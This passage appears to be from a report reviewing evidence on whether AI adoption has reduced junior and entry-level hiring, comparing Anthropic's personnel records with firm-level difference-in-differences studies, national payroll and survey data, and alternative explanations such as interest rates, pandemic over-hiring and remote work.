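Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, speaking about the wider labour market rather than Anthropic, argued that conditions in the occupations most exposed to AI had begun to worsen before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He suggested that companies might be reversing their pandemic hiring, or citing AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

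The listing creates a more immediate conflict of interest than selling a labour-saving product does. Investors will pay more for a company that can grow without adding many staff, and Anthropic's use of agents in its own offices is good advertising for them. This conflict could distort some figures more than others. Researchers have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as an hour of agent work or which measure of output to put first. They have less freedom with the junior share, which comes from personnel records, although they still choose the starting date and how to separate junior from senior staff.

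The paper includes some material that does not help a sales pitch, such as the warning that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact" and the admission that none of the company's measures to protect its staff directly addressed the slowdown in junior hiring. This candour makes deliberate distortion less likely, but it cannot replace an audit.

Anthropic did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment. It has separately announced, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a plan to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data. They would monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. The plan will not address Posada's objection about this study unless Anthropic extends it to personnel records.

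### What the records add, and why Anthropic may be a poor guide

Personnel records cover every hire and give its date, whereas an interviewee may remember only the striking cases. They also avoid the bias of asking customers what a supplier's product has done for them. An interview with one Anthropic manager might have revealed only that the company now hires fewer juniors. The records show that the decline was large, was limited to technical jobs and happened while the company was expanding. Interviews and surveys are still needed to explain the decline.

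Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" of how AI will change work and hiring elsewhere. This would hold only if other employers followed a similar path, which is doubtful for several reasons. In its 2025 study, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers were in a "privileged position", with early access to new tools. Much of its work is also software, which computers can test automatically, and a hospital or building firm has much less work of that kind.

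Anthropic's managers may also expect more from AI than managers elsewhere. A companion survey compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 US adults (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work in four years, compared with 28% among US workers (爱范儿 [ifanr], 2026, *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗*). Training a beginner may take two years, and a manager who thinks AI will do the beginner's job by then has little reason to start, even if AI cannot do it yet. Anthropic's junior hiring may therefore reflect what managers expect AI to do as well as what the company's agents can already do.

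Because Anthropic is growing fast, it can also move staff to other work when AI takes over what they do. One of its design teams used to write short texts for the Claude website, such as greetings. When AI took over that writing in spring 2026, the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. But the authors write that protections for existing staff "will not benefit those not hired to begin with".

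Anthropic can favour experienced engineers because other companies have trained them. With about 3,500 employees, it needs only a small fraction of the engineers on the market. If most software companies did the same, they would face the shortage of senior staff that Friebel and colleagues modelled.

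## Studies of firms before and after they adopt AI

Anthropic's customers and managers had to guess how many people they would have hired without AI, but economists can estimate it from other firms. They use difference-in-differences, as Wilmers and colleagues did for engineers' output, to compare hires and separations at firms that adopted AI with those at similar firms that adopted later or not at all. For hiring, the estimate is

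effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose adopters hired 50 people a quarter before AI and 36 afterwards, while hiring at other firms fell from 40 to 34. The fall of six at other firms is an estimate of how much adopters' hiring would have fallen without AI, for reasons such as higher interest rates. Adopters' hiring fell by 14, so the estimated effect of AI is eight fewer hires a quarter.

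A researcher could also compare percentage changes. Hiring at the other firms fell by 15%, and the same fall would have left adopters with 42.5 hires, so the estimated effect is 6.5 fewer hires. The choice between percentages and counts matters most when adopters are much larger than the firms they are compared with.

### When the comparison fails

The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test this directly because they can't observe how adopters would have changed without AI. They can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, but a later shock may still affect one more than the other.

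The assumption can fail because growing firms are more likely to buy new tools. A software company that wins a large client may buy AI and recruit in the same month, and the new jobs will look like an effect of AI. The assumption can also fail because technology firms, which adopt early, hired heavily in 2021 and cut back in 2022. If the comparison firms also use AI, or stop hiring because they expect to use it soon, the estimate will be too close to zero.

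Raymond and Dillon show that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. They compared firms that had bought an AI coding assistant by mid-2025 with firms that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to the other firms, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. A researcher could have used the first figure to claim that AI destroys jobs, or the second to claim that it creates them. Both figures largely reflect the 2021 boom, when adopters recruited unusually fast. Their later hiring looked low by comparison, and their headcount was higher because most of those recruits were still there.

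### A coding assistant and the contract calendar

Raymond and Dillon's own method, in their November 2026 paper, avoids much of this problem. They studied GitHub Copilot, which in those years mainly completed lines of code and answered programmers' questions in a chat window. GitHub, a platform where companies store and review their code, belongs to Microsoft, where Dillon works.

The study follows 5,414 multinational firms from January 2021 to June 2025. Together they employ 38% of US programmers, and all of them used GitHub before it launched Copilot for companies in January 2023. Licence records show when each firm bought Copilot. The figures on hires and separations come from Revelio Labs, which builds work histories mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

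In a large company, lawyers, security staff and finance managers have to approve new software. They already meet when the firm's GitHub contract comes up for review, so a firm with a review in February 2023 could adopt Copilot more easily than one with a review in November. Those dates were set before Copilot went on sale, so they should have little to do with how many programmers a firm would have wanted without it. A year after its review, a firm was 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review.

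Firms with early and late reviews were in similar industries and had similar staff and hiring rates. Those with early reviews were larger because GitHub's sales teams had originally pursued the biggest accounts at the start of the year. Allowing for different trends by firm size hardly changed the results.

The intervals below follow from the paper's standard errors, except the last, which Raymond and Dillon calculated by repeatedly resampling the firms.

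| Technical workers, one year after the review | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hires | −7.6% | −14% to −0.4% |
| Monthly separations | +2.9% | −5% to +12% |
| Headcount | −1.6% | −5% to +2% |
| Quarterly hires at firms that adopted because of the review | −29% | −61% to +9% |

The first three rows compare all reviewed firms with firms still waiting, but the review changed whether a firm adopted AI in only about one in five cases. To estimate the effect of adoption, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in hiring by the difference in adoption. In logarithms, −0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41, which is a fall of about 34% in monthly hires. The quarterly version of this calculation gives 29%, the figure in the paper's summary. The evidence that hiring fell is reasonably good, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

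A 29% fall would cut the average firm's technical hires from about 55 a quarter to 39. The average firm has more than 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires would barely change its total staff.

The result for separations agrees with what Anthropic's customers said, but it does not settle whether layoffs rose. Separations include resignations, which tend to fall when other firms hire less, and that fall could hide some extra layoffs. The interval rules out a large increase in layoffs among programmers at these firms, but not a small one.

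Raymond and Dillon also checked whether contract reviews coincide with budget cuts. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and firms did not hire fewer accountants after the later reviews. Firms advertised 14% fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, which suggests they wanted fewer people, not that they had trouble finding them.

### Which technical jobs firms stopped filling

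The fall came mainly in junior jobs that consist largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon had Claude read job descriptions and score how much of each job Copilot could help with. Software engineering scored 47% and design engineering 5%. The score and seniority together predicted where hiring would fall, but neither was enough on its own. Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. The share of junior technical recruits who entered code-heavy roles dropped from 72% to 52%.

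This pattern fits task substitution, one of the mechanisms Rost and Stephany describe, better than a general reluctance to train beginners. Firms did not detectably reduce their hiring of junior systems or infrastructure engineers, who also need training but write less code.

Hiring of experienced software engineers did not fall detectably either, though the estimate was a drop of about 15% and too imprecise to rule out a real decline. The people hired for these jobs had an average of 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points.

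Firms also hired 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, while the number of these posts they filled internally did not change significantly. For junior posts, external hires fell by an estimated 9% and internal hires, who may include returning interns, by 10%, but neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The evidence that firms favoured people they already knew is therefore limited to experienced engineers.

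Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms moved technical hiring to India, but their estimates for India were very imprecise. They counted only employees there, so the result does not show whether firms dropped outside contractors, as nine of Anthropic's customers did.

The paper lists several limits. The firms are large and average 47 years old, and smaller ones might respond to cheaper software by expanding. The results cover roughly the first year after a review and an early generation of tools. Agents that complete whole engineering tasks could replace more junior work or start to replace senior work. Some managers may have cut hiring because they expected more from Copilot than it delivered, in which case junior hiring could recover.

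### Adoption inferred from job advertisements

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) identifies AI adopters from job advertisements, since few researchers can see a supplier's licence records. The latest version, from May 2026, covers 281,111 US firms and also uses Revelio's data. Hosseini and Lichtinger searched almost 200 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". They then used a language model to pick out advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had placed at least one such advertisement, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025.

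Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and non-adopters from 2015 to 2022. It began falling at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years, and that trend continued without a visible break.

The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most of these firms had advertised for an integrator, which makes it harder to attribute to automation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for work they expected AI to take over. The firms that later adopted AI may also have already been cutting back for other reasons. To address this possibility, the researchers allowed for different trends in each industry and compared juniors with seniors in the same firm. They also tracked employment from the date of each firm's first integrator advertisement.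 Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was down 8% after eight quarters. A shock that hit all firms at once would not easily produce that pattern.

The decline in junior employment came from less hiring. Relative to non-adopters, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the first figure as a fall of about 80%, but they appear to have divided it by the average for all firms. Adopters are about five times as large as non-adopters and hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter, so the fall was closer to 25% of their own hiring.

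Even that may be too high, because this part of the analysis compares numbers of people rather than percentages. If junior hiring had fallen by 20% everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, hires would have dropped from 15 to 12 at adopters and from about 4 to 3.2 at other firms. The method would then have attributed the difference between those drops, 2.2 hires, to AI. A general fall in resignations could likewise hide a small rise in departures at adopters. The 9% estimate for junior employment avoids this problem because it is proportional.

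### Firms that spent heavily on AI and grew

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found the opposite for entry-level jobs. Two of them work at Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payments and so can see what its customers spend on AI. The third works at Revelio, whose records they used to follow employment at 21,559 US firms. At the firms that spent most on AI, total headcount grew by about 10% after adoption and entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no significant change.

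This is the source of the 10% figure for firms adopting enterprise AI in SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, which adds that the heaviest spenders drove the result. The title of Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* is equally broad, but the text limits the claim to companies that invest heavily.

Even the heavy spenders spent modestly on AI, an average of $33.67 per employee a month in the first three months, against $2.78 for light spenders, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. A heavy spender with 50 employees would pay about $1,700 a month for AI and then add five people, whose wages would cost many times as much. AI may have helped such firms grow, but they may have been growing anyway. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that went on to adopt Copilot were already hiring more before it existed.

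### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about AI in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, marketing and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of jobs and hours up to December 2024, and compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that did not.

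Humlum and Vestergaard found that total hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, and their estimates rule out an effect larger than 2%. They also found no difference in job creation or job losses. People who had worked at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots since before ChatGPT's release kept working as many hours as their counterparts elsewhere.

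In Denmark, the early-career share of employment in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from around 8%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots account for less than a quarter of that decline. These workplaces made up 43% of the total, and the estimates rule out a drop of more than about 0.33 points at each, so together they contributed at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points.

The Danish study compares employers with more AI use to employers with less, rather than to employers with none. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work, though only 7% used one daily. Where employers offered all three, the figures were 93% and 28%. The comparison would also miss employers that had not yet adopted AI but had stopped hiring juniors because they expected it to do the work. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes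 as a possible cause of the national decline.

Of the chatbot users, 85% said they used the time they saved to do other tasks. Anthropic's customers reported more gains in output than reductions in cost. When the time saved goes to other work, a workplace can use a good deal of AI before it needs fewer people.

### British and Swedish firms with high exposure

Bouke Klein Teeselink's 2025 study of the United Kingdom looks at firms with high exposure, meaning that AI could do or speed up much of their employees' work, whether or not the firm uses AI. SIEPR cites the study among those that found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs from 2022 onward.

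ProMarket reports that at highly exposed Swedish employers, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell almost entirely because of reduced hiring. The change in separations was about a quarter as large. Sweden's last-in-first-out principle for dismissals limits employers' choice of whom to let go, but it protects long-serving staff better than recent recruits, so it cannot fully explain why firms kept their youngest employees.

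Sorting firms by exposure to AI relies on their mix of occupations, which was largely in place before ChatGPT. This is an advantage over sorting by adoption, because growing firms choose to adopt AI more often. But an accounting firm counts as exposed even if it has never bought an AI tool, so anything else that reduced demand for office workers after 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

### Why the results differ

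The four studies that measure adoption itself differ in what they counted as AI use and what they measured.

| Study | Where, and end of data | Sign of AI use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Multinationals, mostly based in the US, June 2025 | Copilot licence | Fewer technical hires, no clear rise in separations |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US, March 2025 | Advertisement for an AI integrator | Junior employment about 9% lower |
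| Kharazian and colleagues | US, February 2026 | Spending on AI | Employment up about 10% at heavy spenders |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | Employer encourages chatbots | No effect on total hours larger than 2% |

Differences between countries probably explain little of the disagreement among these studies. Humlum and Vestergaard say that hiring and firing cost about as much in Denmark as in the United States, and the two studies that disagree most are both of American firms.

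The difference between the two results comes more from what each study measured. In a firm with more than 8,000 employees, sixteen fewer technical hires a quarter add up to less than 1% of staff after a year. The Danish study would not detect an effect that small on total hours, so its result is compatible with Raymond and Dillon's.

The Danish result is harder to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's. If early-career jobs make up 8% of employment, cutting them by 9% lowers their share by about 0.7 points, twice the largest drop consistent with the Danish estimates. However, the two papers define juniors differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters also recruited people to build AI into their operations, which probably changes a firm's work more than encouraging employees to use a chatbot, as the Danish adopters did. The Danish data also end three months earlier, when fewer firms had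 started building AI into their operations.

None of this explains why entry-level jobs rose 12% at Ramp's heavy spenders while junior jobs fell 9% at Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters. Both papers cover the United States, use Revelio's data and overlap in time. The kind of firm may explain part of the gap. Ramp's customers skew towards technology companies, as SIEPR notes, and some may have used AI to expand. Selection may explain the rest, since firms choose whether to spend on AI or advertise for AI staff, and those choices reflect their prospects. Raymond and Dillon's evidence deserves the most weight on the direction of the effect, because the timing of contracts gave firms a reason to adopt that had little to do with their prospects.

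Most of the data in these studies come from before companies widely used the kind of agents that Anthropic's customers described in 2026, so the studies are a better guide to how firms respond to an AI assistant than to how they respond to a system that can do a whole task.

### Why effects within firms do not add up

Difference-in-differences estimates how adopters changed relative to other firms. If AI changes employment by a at adopters and by b at the others, the method estimates a − b. With adopters employing a share s of all workers, the effect on the whole economy is

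b + s(a − b).

Economists call b the "missing intercept" because the comparison removes it, so the same estimate can fit different changes in total employment. Suppose adopters employ half of all workers and the estimate is −8%. If AI has no effect on other firms, total employment falls by 4%. If the other firms hire the people adopters turn away and grow by 4%, total employment does not change. If they lose customers to the adopters and shrink by 6%, total employment falls by 10%.

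Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, which would make b positive. Growth at adopters can be misleading in the same way, because if Ramp's heavy spenders grew by taking clients from competitors, some of their new jobs replaced jobs elsewhere.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that b was close to zero in Denmark, because adopters affect other firms mainly by changing how many people they employ or what they pay, and the Danish adopters changed neither. The exposed occupations also kept a steady 20% share of all hours worked. This argument does not cover firms that cut hiring in anticipation of AI, because they would do so even if nothing changed at the adopters.

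Raymond and Dillon estimated how much of the general slump in technical hiring was due to Copilot. Between 2022 and 2024, average hiring at the firms they studied fell by 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2. If they apply the average effect of a contract review to every firm, Copilot accounts for 10% of that fall. If they apply the larger effect of adoption only to the firms that the review persuaded to adopt, it accounts for 19%. If every adopter responded as strongly as those firms, it accounts for 51%. All three estimates assume that Copilot had no effect on hiring at firms that did not adopt it.

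## National payroll, household and job-posting data

Studies of individual firms cannot show whether the people one employer turns away find work at another. National data cover people wherever they work, but rarely record whether their employers use AI. Researchers therefore apply difference-in-differences to occupations instead of firms. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare how the most and least exposed have fared since ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

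National data can show a small effect on hiring even when the effect at firms that use AI is large. A bookkeeper whose employer bans AI has the same exposure score as one whose employer has automated most of its invoices. SIEPR reports that about 20% of US firms use AI, based on the Census Bureau's business survey. Suppose these firms employ 30% of bookkeepers and cut their hiring of bookkeepers by 20%. If other firms hire as before, bookkeeper hiring falls by only 6% nationally.

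*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) reports that the most exposed workers earn 47% more on average than the least exposed and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. The two groups might therefore have diverged even without AI.

### How Anthropic measures observed exposure

Many of these studies use scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 for the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

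Massenkoff and McCrory added data on what people actually use Claude for. They count a task as covered if a language model could speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works on the task with Claude gets half. An occupation's observed exposure is the average weight of its tasks, allowing for the time each one takes:

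observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × weight of task).

Suppose a support agent spends 40% of the day on routine questions that Claude can answer alone, 30% drafting longer replies with its help, and 30% on calls Claude does not handle. The agent's observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55, or 55%.

Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Similarly, a model could help authorise prescription refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do so.

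Observed exposure reflects adoption better than a purely theoretical score does, but it describes an occupation rather than an employer. It is also based on use of one company's product, so it understates exposure in jobs where people mostly use other AI tools.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who have no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. They found similar results when they changed the cutoff for high exposure or used unemployment insurance claims instead of the survey.

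The smallest effect this method could detect is a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point in the exposed group relative to the other group. The exposed group's unemployment rate was about 3%, so it would have had to reach roughly 4%. The group is a quarter of the US workforce, or about 40 million people, so AI could have put several hundred thousand of them out of work without the study detecting it. The study would have detected a doubling of their unemployment rate, like the national one in the 2007–09 recession. The result is therefore good evidence against mass unemployment among exposed workers, but it doesn't rule out smaller waves of layoffs.

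SIEPR found a similar pattern using a different measure of exposure. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* that McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative deterioration. McCrory attributed this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. There is no O*NET occupation in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors.

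AI seldom replaces a whole worker, but if it saves part of many workers' time, their employer can still leave the next vacancy unfilled.

### Young workers starting exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 either. But the survey can assign unemployed people to an occupation only if they have worked before, so it misses many graduates looking for a first job. The researchers therefore also counted how many people that age started a new job each month.

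About 2% of younger workers started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate stayed stable. Their rate of entry into the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Since ChatGPT's release, it has averaged 14% less than in 2022. Workers over 25 saw no similar decline. TechInformed notes that Anthropic corrected the chart of these results three days after publication because it had swapped the labels of the two groups.

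The 14% figure is only just statistically significant, and a fall in job starts does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, because job starts include moves from one employer to another. If a young analyst stays in the same job because other firms are hiring less, there is one fewer job start but the same number of analysts. Some young people who were not hired may have returned to education or taken a different kind of job.

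### Payroll records for young workers

ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers, is a much larger source. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorted occupations into fifths using the scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

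Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of this headline 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than the decline in the more exposed ones.

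The next table compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, at firms that ADP has followed since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Difference in employment growth | Allowing for share of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
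| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the first figure for the youngest group clearly differs from zero. Its 95% interval runs from about −25 to −11 points, while the interval for the 9.1-point estimate runs from about −20 to +1.

Which of those two estimates is better depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, researchers should control for education and use the smaller estimate. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The data cannot easily settle this because education and exposure to AI overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates.

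Using Anthropic's data on Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but found no similar fall where people mostly used it as an aid. A general decline in office work would not obviously explain this difference.

ADP's clients may not represent the country, which is a more serious concern. They are larger than the average employer, and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, and the survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update, attributes the discrepancy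 mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to a revision of the survey's population weights. The 19% figure therefore reasonably describes the firms in the sample but may be much too high for the United States.

Government hiring records partly support the payroll study. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes work by Lee Tucker that found early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, although some of the decline may have begun earlier.

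### Fewer hires or more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also calculated how often people joined and left their employers. Since 2022 both rates have fallen at every age and level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, and separations fell at least as much. If AI were pushing people out of their jobs, one would expect separations to have fallen less in the most exposed occupations.

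This is the best national evidence for what Anthropic's customers described, and it agrees with the studies of adopting firms by Raymond and Dillon and by Hosseini and Lichtinger. Layoffs could still have risen, however, because a larger fall in resignations would hide the increase. If resignations fell from 20 per 100 workers to 14 while layoffs rose from four to six, total separations would fall from 24 to 20. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

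### Interest rates and pandemic over-hiring

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet in which job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the drop began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates fit this timing better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release.

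Employers cannot have cut hiring in mid-2022 because of a product that had not yet been released, so something else must have started the decline. It is less clear that interest rates explain why it continued. The gap in the payroll data kept widening through June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's usual sensitivity to interest rates changed the estimate for young workers only from −17.9 to −17.8 points. That small change is weaker evidence against interest rates than it appears, though, because the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, such as construction materials or cars.

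Over-hiring during the pandemic is easier to see in the data. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise, returning the two groups roughly to where they had started by November 2022. The other 17 points came later. A correction for over-hiring should have stopped near the old level, unless firms had come to see even that level as too high.

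Leaving out technology companies, the best-known over-hirers, reduces the estimate only slightly, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it. Over-hiring probably explains much of the fall before ChatGPT's release but rather little of what followed.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer remote work as an alternative explanation. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company gets less out of hiring beginners when its staff work from home. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI also switched to remote work in 2020.

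Their study used online professional profiles and job postings to track the share of new hires who were junior. On its own, exposure to AI was strongly associated with a fall in that share. The association weakened considerably when they also controlled for how many postings in an occupation offered remote or hybrid work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring. One possible reason for the different result is that they defined juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role. A 30-year-old who changes career and takes an entry-level role is junior only by Lambert and Schindler's definition. In the payroll data, allowing for remote work reduced the gap in young people's employment from 17.9 points to 15.2.

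Researchers can separate the effects of AI and remote work only in the few occupations where high exposure to AI and the ability to work from home do not coincide. Family therapists can often work remotely but have relatively low exposure to AI, while bank tellers and receptionists have high exposure but must usually work in person. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment still grew more slowly where exposure was higher, so remote work cannot be the whole explanation. But Lambert and Schindler's result is a good reason not to attribute the whole decline in junior hiring to AI, especially in studies that rely on online profiles.

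The two causes may also work together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms that had adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

### Studies that found no distinct effect on juniors

Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates. They also cite a 2026 OECD study among those that found either no distinct decline in junior hiring or no rise in unemployment after language models appeared.

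Graduates' unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. Fairlie and Wu examined whether it rose by more than a generally weaker job market would explain, and their result is evidence against a large effect of AI. The result is compatible with a smaller change in the jobs graduates get, since those who settle for other work are not counted as unemployed.

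The OECD's result conflicts more directly with the payroll study if it concerns hiring. A study of job postings in 110 economies by Ando and colleagues, which Rost and Stephany also describe, conflicts more directly with it too. Postings fell in exposed occupations relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found no significant link between exposure and employment among people aged 20 to 29 after allowing for remote work and the recession.

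Job postings measure hiring imperfectly. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and AI has made advertisements easier to write. SIEPR notes that US postings for software developers have recently grown faster than those for other occupations. This could mean that demand is recovering or that employers are in less of a hurry to fill the jobs they advertise. Payroll records avoid this problem. Still, if AI were having a large effect on beginners everywhere, it should show up in more of these sources than it does.

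### A general slowdown in hiring

American employers have been hiring less in general while laying off few people. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job openings and labour turnover, monthly hires were about 3.3% of employment in 2025, down from about 3.9% in 2019. Monthly layoffs were about 1.1%, slightly lower than in 2019. With roughly 159 million jobs, employers are making nearly a million fewer hires a month than they would at the 2019 rate.

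AI is unlikely to be the main cause of such a broad hiring slowdown, because hiring rates have also fallen in the occupations least exposed to it. This matters for interpreting Anthropic's interviews, because a researcher in 2026 would have found reduced hiring and few layoffs at many American companies, whether or not they used AI. Managers who had bought Claude could easily have attributed that pattern to AI.

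A general hiring slowdown can even make the number of young workers fall more in AI-exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. Suppose every employer began to hire 10% fewer beginners in late 2022. In an occupation that people enter at 22, after college, almost all workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 would have joined after the cut, so there would be nearly 10% fewer of them. In an occupation that people enter at 18, almost all workers aged 22 to 25 would have joined before the cut, so their number would hardly have changed. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so they would show a larger drop in young workers.

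Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the age at which people start work explains the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI. They looked at jobs that do not require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21. Both showed a similar gap, which suggests that starting age does not explain all of it. The slowdown probably explains why hiring is weak overall, and AI may help to explain why it is weakest for beginners in exposed jobs.

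### The missing white-collar jobs

The US economy has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would imply, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the report's explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". RAISE US is a nonprofit that funds training for workers affected by AI, and its main partners include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

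The estimate compares actual employment of about 31.9 million with the 33.4 million that would exist if growth had followed its 2005–19 trend. About 700,000 of the difference is an observed fall in employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder is growth that the trend predicted but that did not occur.

A different trend gives a very different number. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, used growth from 2015 to 2019 and found a shortfall twice as large. Levanon is Burning Glass's chief economist. Part of the difference comes from the choice of jobs, since the 3 million is about 8% of the expected total, which implies about 37.5 million expected jobs and 34.5 million actual ones. But the trend matters a great deal even for one set of jobs. The number missing is

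jobs in December 2019 × (1 + annual growth)^years − jobs now.

Levanon's figures imply about 33.4 million jobs in December 2019. Different growth rates over the next 6.2 years give these results:

| Assumed annual growth | Expected jobs in early 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (the 2015–19 rate) | 37.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.5% | 36.6 million | 2.1 million |
| 1.0% | 35.5 million | 1.0 million |
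| 0.5% | 34.4 million | none |

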